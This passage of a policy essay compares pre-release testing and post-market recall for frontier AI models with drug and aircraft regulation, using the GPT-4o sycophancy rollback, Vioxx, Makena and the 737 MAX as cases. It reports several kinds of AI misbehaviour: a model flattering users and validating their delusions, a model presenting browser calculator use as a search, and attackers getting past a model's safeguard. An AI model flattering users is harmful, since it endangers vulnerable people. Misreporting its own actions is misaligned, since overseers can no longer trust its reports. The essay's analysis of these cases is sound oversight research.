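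The law also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also provides a separate channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. State officials could learn that a company's staff were using a dangerous model months before its release, although the law gives them no power to make the company stop.

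The reporting rules in California's SB 53 were partly a political choice. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms, extensive testing before launch and incident reports within 72 hours. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the rigid testing rules. SB 53 also allows 15 days for most incident reports, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The firm says the law focuses on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations.

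California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). But a company that publishes an accurate report has met its duty to report, even if the findings are alarming, and any reaction is then up to customers, journalists and other governments.

### The federal order: early access by agreement

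Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, offers the US government evidence much earlier than the Model Report offers it to the EU. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose these partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure. If the public gets the model only after the partners have tried it, the government could have access for more than a month before general release.

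But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offered access for two days would still comply with the order's wording. The order also focuses on cyber risks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon, but poor at hacking, might not be covered.

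The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers. The public gets little direct evidence from the arrangement because the order keeps what developers share confidential and doesn't require agencies to publish their findings.

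The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Is the voluntary framework really a licence?

The administration has described the framework as voluntary from the start. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The order also criticises the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints". By the administration's account, a company takes part because it wants the government's help in finding dangers and protecting important systems, and it can release its model without doing so.

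Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers who saw this have good reason to think that skipping a voluntary review could hurt their business. If companies won't release a model until officials seem satisfied, the voluntary review works much like a licence.

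I'd put the disagreement mostly down to two different uses of the word "licence".

The administration is legally right about its order, because the order gives officials no power to refuse a release. But Conner's label better describes the pressure on companies. The clearest test would be whether the government responded if a developer released a covered model without taking part, or against officials' advice.

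An ordinary licence would also give developers protections this framework lacks. An applicant can normally read the criteria, get a decision and challenge a refusal. This framework's standard may change without notice, so developers can't plan around it and the public can't tell whether officials have applied it consistently.

### What would the bills before Congress require?

The order leaves testing voluntary, but some members of Congress want to require it by law. Requiring tests before deployment would produce evidence while the developer could still delay the release, but officials would need a separate power to block the release.

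According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, assessment and security testing. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A large fine can discourage a release, but a rich company may decide to pay it.

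### Knowing before release, and having time to act

Suppose a developer launches a hosted model in the EU and sends the AI Office an interim report the same day. Officials doubt the developer's argument that its safeguards will stop people from getting help with a biological weapon. They can ask for the missing results, request access to the model, consult the board, run an evaluation and then seek a restriction. They may be able to shorten this process in an emergency, but customers can use the model in the meantime. If the developer had published the weights instead, even a quick restriction couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

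The US government may get a model weeks before the public does, but the order gives it no power to act on what it finds. In June it had to use export controls, which are designed to keep technology away from foreigners, to deal with a weakness in a model's safeguards. California's officials can learn about risks from internal use even earlier, but they have no power to stop a release.

A developer that knows it must justify a release to a regulator with the power to fine it may fix a problem before writing the report. The AI Office also talks to developers throughout the year, so it can sometimes raise concerns before launch, when the company can still change its decision. The effect of these conversations depends on what the company chooses to share and how seriously it takes the Office's response.

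The EU could close much of the gap by requiring the full Model Report a few weeks before launch and allowing the AI Office to extend the wait if it found a serious problem. Unlike a licence, this would let a release go ahead automatically if officials raised no objection. But it would delay safe models too, and it would help only if the AI Office had enough skilled staff to examine the results before launch.

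## What can be learned only after a product is in use?

Even if the AI Office received every test result weeks before a launch, it would miss some dangers that only appear once many people use the product. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. Drug companies must test a new medicine on people for years before selling it, yet regulators still add serious warnings to many medicines long after approval.

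### What a drug trial can miss

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it. FDA's *Step 3* gives the typical size of each phase.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers mainly learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | How much of the drug people tolerate, and its immediate side effects |
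| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | More about side effects, and how to design the larger trials |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps patients; most of the safety data |

Phase 4 trials, with several thousand patients, take place after approval.

Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. The drug could still cause it, and a simple formula gives an upper limit on how often. If the drug harms a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

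Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. They wanted to remind surgeons who reported no complications that their true complication rate might not be zero.

For 3,000 patients, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If two million people later took the drug, up to 2,000 of them could suffer liver failure, which would still be consistent with the trial's results. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 100,000, a trial of 3,000 has only about a 3% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the company would need to give the drug to 300,000 people.

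Real trials often provide weaker evidence than this. Only people who took the drug count towards n, so if half of the 3,000 got a placebo, the limit rises to 1 in 500. Earlier Yale research, described in Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed by Major Safety*, found that most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. A six-month trial can't rule out a harm that takes two years to develop, however many people are in it.

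The rule also assumes that researchers would recognise a case caused by the drug. That is reasonable for a very unusual illness, but not for a heart attack. If 15 of 1,500 patients on a placebo and 18 of 1,500 on the drug have heart attacks, the drug may have caused the three extra heart attacks, or the difference may be luck, and the trial is too small to tell.

### How often new drugs turn out to have problems

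Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined this question in a study published in JAMA in 2017. They followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. These were 183 pharmaceuticals and 39 biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms), and follow-up ended on February 28, 2017, HealthDay (2017) reports. The median follow-up was 11.7 years.

By then, 71 of the drugs (32%) had had at least one safety event. There were 123 events in all: 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent warning on a label), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals from the market (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Events were more common among biologics, psychiatric drugs, and drugs approved through a faster route or close to the FDA's deadline.

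The withdrawn drugs were Bextra (an anti-inflammatory), Zelnorm (for irritable bowel syndrome) and Raptiva (for psoriasis). Bextra and Zelnorm raised concerns about harm to the heart and blood vessels, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary illness in a trial. Raptiva increased the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection, a kind of harm that is unlikely to appear in a trial at all.

The study counted official actions. Some were over fairly minor problems, and a new warning can make a useful drug safer to prescribe, so 32% is not the share of drugs that the FDA should have rejected. The study would also have missed any harm that nobody had noticed. Downing told Brennan that the analysis couldn't show whether the FDA was finding the "right number" of problems, but he thought it might be possible to find them sooner.

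A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, gives a much higher figure for cancer drugs. Of 52 drugs that the FDA approved by its accelerated route from 2011 to 2020, 36 had later safety actions, after a median of 2.2 years. But the study also counted additions to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" on a label, which account for most of the total. Only six of the drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

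### How post-market surveillance works

The oldest method is to ask people to report problems. In the United States, doctors, manufacturers and patients can send reports about vaccines to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), even if they don't know that the vaccine caused the problem. Staff request medical records for the serious cases, and physicians review them. Similar systems, including FAERS in the United States and EudraVigilance in Europe, collect reports on other medicines.

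These spontaneous reports cover everyone who takes a product, so they can reveal extremely rare harms, but most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions, and 95% of serious ones, went unreported, according to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of the episodes had been reported to the national programme.

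The missing cases aren't a random sample. *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen’s Neuropsychiatric Safety* lists some common reasons for not reporting: people don't know about the system, find it hard to use, think the reaction is minor or fear the consequences. A doctor who has never heard of a side effect may not suspect the drug at all. So a drug with many reports may just be one that doctors watch closely.

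Many reports also describe coincidences. Among millions of vaccinated adults, some will die within weeks of vaccination for unrelated reasons. By April 21, 2021, VAERS had received 88 reports of deaths after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) found that three involved a rare clotting disorder and that, after preliminary reviews, none of the others appeared to be connected with the vaccine.

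Active monitoring avoids some of these problems. Researchers can use hospital records or insurance claims to find everyone who took a drug, count how many later received a particular diagnosis, and compare them with similar patients who didn't take it. This gives them a rate, which spontaneous reports alone can't provide, and nobody has to suspect the drug in advance. But doctors choose who gets which drug, and if they give a new one mainly to their sickest patients, it will look more dangerous than it is. Downing recommended linking large sets of such records to find harms earlier.

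Another active method is to ask patients directly. For COVID-19 vaccines, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent volunteers text messages with links to short health surveys. Nearly 339,000 recipients of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine answered at least one, and 76% reported a reaction such as tiredness or headache in the first week. The surveys measured common side effects well, but a group that size would be expected to include only one or two cases of the clotting disorder, based on the rate established later.

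### The vaccine pause of April 2021

The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on February 27, 2021. Forty-five days later, on April 13, the FDA and the CDC recommended that doctors stop using it while the agencies investigated six cases of a blood clot in the brain combined with a low level of platelets. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, said Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, which works out to fewer than one known case per million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48.

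The agencies could act on six cases because the combination was so unusual. Doctors in Europe had also recently described similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses related technology. American doctors needed to be told urgently because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. The evidence was useful both for treating people who had already had the vaccine and for deciding whether to keep giving it.

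The trial before authorisation had included one case, in a man, which MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) mention in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* alongside the 15 cases confirmed by April 21. One case in a trial could easily be due to chance, and only the later cases made the pattern clear.

On April 23, the committee that advises the CDC voted 10–4 to reaffirm its recommendation of the vaccine for all adults, now with a warning about clots. Its members had seen a model in which resuming vaccination at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 over six months, with 26 expected cases of the clotting disorder. The pause may have damaged confidence in the vaccine. Surveys found that the share of adults willing to take it fell from 49% before the pause to 19% on April 19.

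Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, later counted 54 cases and eight deaths among people vaccinated by the end of August, or 3.8 cases per million doses. At that rate, a trial would have needed to vaccinate almost 800,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing one case.

Of the 54 patients, 39 had received the vaccine before the pause, so the agencies acted when they knew of about one in six of the cases that eventually emerged from those doses. Some of the other patients had probably not fallen ill yet, and the later count also included clots outside the brain. Nearly a third of the 54 were men, which nobody could have predicted from the first six cases. In December 2021, when other vaccines were plentiful, the committee recommended those instead.

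### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This problem was much more common than the clotting disorder, but OpenAI's tests still didn't stop it from reaching the public. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

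OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions clearly showed that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had some warning before the launch. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had at the time and how it used that evidence.

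| Evidence before release | Result | How OpenAI used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good | Counted in favour of launching |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it | Counted heavily in favour |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Treated as subjective and outweighed |
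| A launch test for sycophancy | None existed | Nothing to weigh |

OpenAI later called the decision to launch wrong. The decision is understandable, since numbers supported the launch and the evidence against it was a feeling. The launch rules also made that feeling easier to overrule, because the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

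The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for the update, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests also measured thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the test meant to check the training.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), suggests that the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account implies. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

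So OpenAI could have measured this fault before launch, without 500 million users, but it had no test for it. If even one reply in 20 was noticeably sycophantic, 60 suitable test conversations would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one such reply. The clots, by contrast, were too rare for a trial to establish.

Some of the possible harm was much harder to see than the flattery. Most of the people who complained found the praise ridiculous. Someone whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged might have been delighted with it, and so among the least likely to report a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. They also report that the restored version was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic.

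The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Like spontaneous reports about a drug, these cases are a reason to investigate but can't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparison group, that rate doesn't show how many of those users would have been ill anyway.

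After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the quantitative results looked good.

### Rehearsing real use before release

Developers can now learn some of this earlier. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Other AI models then check the new answers for misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see how well the simulation predicted its behaviour.

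In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations to test whether a simulation could predict how a model would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but in the worst one for GPT-5.4, the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, instead of the predicted 1.7, because the simulation had not reproduced its working environment closely enough.

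OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent one message a week, behaviour at that rate would occur 2,500 times a week. The method also replaces only one answer at a time, so it can't show what months of flattery do to a person.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

People keep finding new uses for an AI model. Patients sometimes misuse drugs, but they don't get ideas for new uses from a drug's chemistry. OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A model can therefore become riskier without changing, and last year's conversations may be a poor guide to what users will ask next year.

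Attackers are a bigger problem for the rule of three. The formula assumes that the cases in a test resemble the cases that will come later. If 3,000 ordinary conversations produce no dangerous answer, we can reasonably conclude that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar conversations will. But an attacker searches for the one wording that works, and can then reuse it and share it with others, so no number of failed attacks gives a reliable limit on what the next attacker will manage. Amazon's researchers, for example, got past one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards despite the testing before its launch.

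AI models also change much faster than medicines. A drug has the same active ingredient four years after approval, so reports from different years can be combined. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and changed the model's instructions overnight when the last update went wrong. A provider could change a hosted model every week, and reports about different versions are harder to combine.

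In one respect, the provider of a hosted model is much better placed than a drug regulator, because it can examine conversations directly instead of waiting for someone to file a report. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, the provider would have three million to examine in about an hour. If a failure never appeared in those, that would be enough to put an upper limit of 1 in a million on its rate. The provider does have to know what to look for, and users' privacy limits how it can search.

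Outsiders don't have that advantage. OpenAI acknowledges that often only the companies that built the models have the most informative evidence about how they behave. When its researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations, instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results were still useful, but much less precise. A developer whose open-weight model runs on other people's computers may not see any of the conversations either.

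In medicine, doctors and patients can report problems directly to a public agency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a similar system for AI, open to users as well as developers. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a regulator should run it, because the company deploying a model may have reason to hide problems. Such a system would miss many incidents, as the US vaccine reporting system VAERS does, but an overseer could learn of a problem before the developer disclosed it.

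## Do regulators act on evidence that arrives after approval?

Discovering a problem after release only helps if somebody then acts on it. Even leaving aside the harm done by then, the power to withdraw a product makes late evidence as good as early evidence only if overseers will withdraw a product over the same findings that would have led them to refuse it.

The FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, have each let products stay on the market after a serious warning.

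| Product | Warning | Next decision | Withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 737 MAX | December 2018: the FAA predicts more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix | Keep flying, with a warning to pilots | March 13, 2019, after a second crash |
| Vioxx, a painkiller | 2000: a trial finds about four times as many heart attacks as with an older drug | Add the finding to the label in 2002 | September 30, 2004, by the manufacturer |
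| Makena, for preventing premature birth | 2019: a trial finds no benefit | Propose withdrawal in 2020, hold a hearing in 2022 | April 6, 2023 |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion quickly fell on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to remind pilots how to respond to this kind of malfunction. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive but deleted the reference, and most pilots first learned of the system from a message Boeing sent to airlines on November 10.

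On December 3, FAA staff estimated that if MCAS was left unchanged, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the agency expected to be ready by July 2019. This account comes from the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA.

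A rough calculation helps explain the decision. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Roughly 350 aircraft flying from December to July add up to about 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%. That is high by airline standards, but an official could have thought it tolerable for a few months.

However, the estimate assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If the true figure was 1 in 10, the chance of a crash before July was almost 20%. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because in a simulator in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to react to an MCAS malfunction and had called the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a reaction time of four seconds. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about the test pilot's result.

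In the five months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft. On February 14, 2019, the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two congressmen on the crash, which the agency was describing as a "one-off".

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, killing 157 people. By March 12, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA announced that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

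The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had disagreed and recommended grounding the aircraft because the two accidents looked similar (Associated Press, in The Independent). One engineer's preliminary estimate put the chance of another crash at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days (same Associated Press story, in MarketBeat, 2023).

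FAA leaders wanted better data before grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. On the morning of March 13, 2019, Boeing showed them that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths, and that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage was in a position that allowed the flight-control software MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

Foreign authorities had acted before this evidence arrived. They treated a second unexplained crash as reason enough to ground the plane, whereas the FAA wanted proof that the crashes were connected. HSToday reports that the inspector general found the FAA's steps after the accidents followed its own risk process, so rule-breaking by officials doesn't fully explain the delay.

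### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, ran a trial called VIGOR, hoping to show that the drug was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took Vioxx or the older drug naproxen. The results, published in November 2000, showed fewer serious stomach problems with Vioxx. But 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

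Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did not harm it. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. But to explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the two drugs, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of them, far more than aspirin does.

The FDA's advisers discussed the findings in February 2001, and the new label followed in April 2002. The agency could not then order label changes, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck.

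The answer came from a trial that Merck had set up to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group, and people who took Vioxx had roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those who took the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) note in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* that the company's statement referred to unpublished trial data and did not mention deaths.

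If the FDA had seen VIGOR's results before approving Vioxx, it could have held back approval until Merck compared the drug with a placebo. But Vioxx was already on sale when the results came out, and millions of people took it while experts argued about whether naproxen, the comparison drug in the trial, protected the heart. In February 2005, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 to allow it back on the market, but it never returned.

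### Makena

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it in February 2011 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition to go on sale based on early evidence that it will probably help. For Makena, that evidence was a trial in which women who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. That trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one.

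The second trial of Makena, which had nearly four times as many participants as the first, found no clear effect on births before 35 weeks or on the health of newborns. The FDA's advisers recommended withdrawing the drug in the autumn of 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal almost a year later, on October 5, 2020 (Mezher, 2020, *FDA seeks withdrawal of Makena, generics from market*).

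The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA granted the request in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022, after more than a year of preparations that included disputes over documents. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the arguments made at the hearing.

By then even Covis, the company that owned Makena, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed the drug's benefit. Covis argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and it identified 87 higher-risk participants whom the drug seemed to have helped. FDA staff objected that the company had devised its analyses after seeing the results, and that one of the analyses failed when the staff applied it to the first trial. They also pointed out that women were risking known side effects, including blood clots and allergic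 reactions, for an unproven benefit.

The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market. In April 2023 the FDA withdrew the drug's approval, effective immediately, and refused the company's request for a delay, according to BioPharma Dive. Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it because of promising early data. In all earlier cases, manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs themselves once the FDA made clear that it intended to order a withdrawal.

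### Why recall is harder than refusal

Once a product is approved, it usually stays on the market while questions about it remain unanswered. A company that asks for more time therefore keeps its sales, whereas before approval it would lose them. The failure of Makena's second trial to confirm a benefit was sufficient legal grounds for the FDA to withdraw the drug, without proof that it was useless. But the manufacturer could keep selling it for the two and a half years between the FDA's proposal to withdraw it and the agency's final decision.

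In practice, people also start asking for stronger evidence, namely proof that a drug does not work. One adviser on Makena said she abstained from the vote on whether it worked because nobody could say that it was ineffective either. Another, Dr Ellenberg, pointed out that no study can definitively prove that a drug has no effect. Overseers who wait for such proof will never withdraw a drug for being ineffective.

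Users also come to depend on the product. Makena was the only available treatment of its kind, and some patients told the hearing how it had helped them. Covis warned that without it, women would turn to versions mixed by pharmacies under weaker quality controls. Wide use can make it harder to find out whether a product works. The patient representative said that if she joined a trial while Makena was on sale, she would find a way to get it, which would defeat the purpose of assigning some women a placebo. But one adviser feared that people would be reluctant to join a trial of a drug the FDA had just withdrawn.

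The body that approved a product has to reconsider its own judgment. When staff of the House Transportation Committee asked Bahrami whether the MAX's reliance on one sensor and several other discoveries had raised serious red flags for him, he said no, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. He had played no part in certifying the aircraft, but he was defending an assumption behind that decision.

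David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, made a similar complaint after the Vioxx withdrawal. He told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the group that approved a drug was also responsible for acting against it later, and tended to deny that anything was wrong. Another FDA official defended the agency's handling of Vioxx at the same hearing. Officials who review new evidence with the same assumptions they used the first time will often reach the same conclusion, even if they aren't protecting their reputations.

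Replacing the decision-makers can help, but it takes time. The FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, stepped aside from the Makena case because of her earlier involvement, and the agency's chief scientist took over her role in it.

### The return of GPT-4o

An AI company can find it difficult to withdraw a model that people depend on, even when no regulator is involved. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing something like a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and Sam Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

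OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and did not present this as a safety recall, so we can't infer from the episode whether the company would have given in if it had considered the model dangerous. But OpenAI had tried to reduce the model's flattery that April, and some of the people who wanted it back valued its warmth. A chatbot that encourages unhealthy attachment will tend to have users who strongly object to its removal, some of whom it may be harming.

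OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. The company had waited six months, which let most people move to newer models on their own. A delay like that is sensible when retiring an ordinary product but not when dealing with an urgent danger.

### How long withdrawals usually take

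The MAX, Vioxx and Makena are famous partly because their overseers were slow to act. They help explain how delays happen, but we can't use them to estimate how common delays are or how often regulators rightly ignore a false alarm.

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) measured the time from the first published report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal in any country. The median was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, it was three years, and the middle half of the delays ranged from less than a year to eight years. Earlier reports did not lead to correspondingly faster withdrawals.

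A 2015 study covered drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of deaths. Of 81 such drugs launched after 1950, 31 (38%) left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 (47%) took more than two years. The delay between the first reported death and withdrawal had not consistently shortened over six decades.

Both studies included only drugs that somebody eventually withdrew. They left out drugs that were wrongly suspected and rightly kept on sale. They also left out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale everywhere, and including those would make regulators look slower. The first report of a death is often weak evidence. A regulator that withdrew every drug after one such report would remove many good ones, so not all of this delay was a mistake.

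Drugs that lose accelerated approval seem to be withdrawn sooner than they used to be. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, found that drugs approved in the program's first two decades and later withdrawn had typically been on the market for about ten years. For those approved from 2012 to 2021, the median was 3.5 years. But the study ended in 2021, so it missed any later withdrawals of the newer drugs, which makes the improvement look bigger than it was.

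Doctors can act on published evidence before the regulator does. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* followed the use of cancer drugs that later lost their accelerated approvals. It reports that these drugs accounted for 35.5% of new treatments before a negative trial was published and 15.7% between publication and withdrawal. Publishing the results therefore probably protected many patients, but some new treatments still used a drug that had failed its trial.

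### Fast recalls and needless refusals

Some overseers act quickly. American health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of six cases, and the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. Among eight weight-loss drugs that act on the brain in a similar way, the median time from the first reported reaction to withdrawal was one year, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*.

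A temporary pause is probably easier to order than a permanent withdrawal, because officials don't have to declare that the original approval was wrong. A pause is also easier to order when users have an alternative, as most Americans did when the vaccine pause began.

Refusing a product too readily can also do harm. Officials who approve a dangerous drug may have to explain it to Congress, but if they delay a good drug for two years, they rarely hear from the patients it would have saved, since nobody can identify them. A regulator that faces no consequences for delay may therefore ask for more evidence than patients would want.

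Accelerated approval is an attempt to avoid this. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that three-quarters of 57 approvals for conditions other than cancer later became regular approvals, and that the program made drugs available about 4.5 years sooner. Beakes-Read and her colleagues, who worked for the drug company Amgen, call the occasional failure an expected tradeoff for faster access. Their argument is reasonable, although Amgen benefits from faster approvals. But the tradeoff gets worse the longer failed drugs stay on sale. The study counts only one drug in the group as withdrawn for lack of evidence that it worked, and that drug had been approved for more than 11 years.

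In December 2022, Congress tried to shorten the wait for confirmatory evidence while keeping early access to drugs. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The law also changed the procedure for withdrawing approval, but Witten notes that the new procedure did not apply to cases already in progress, such as Makena's.

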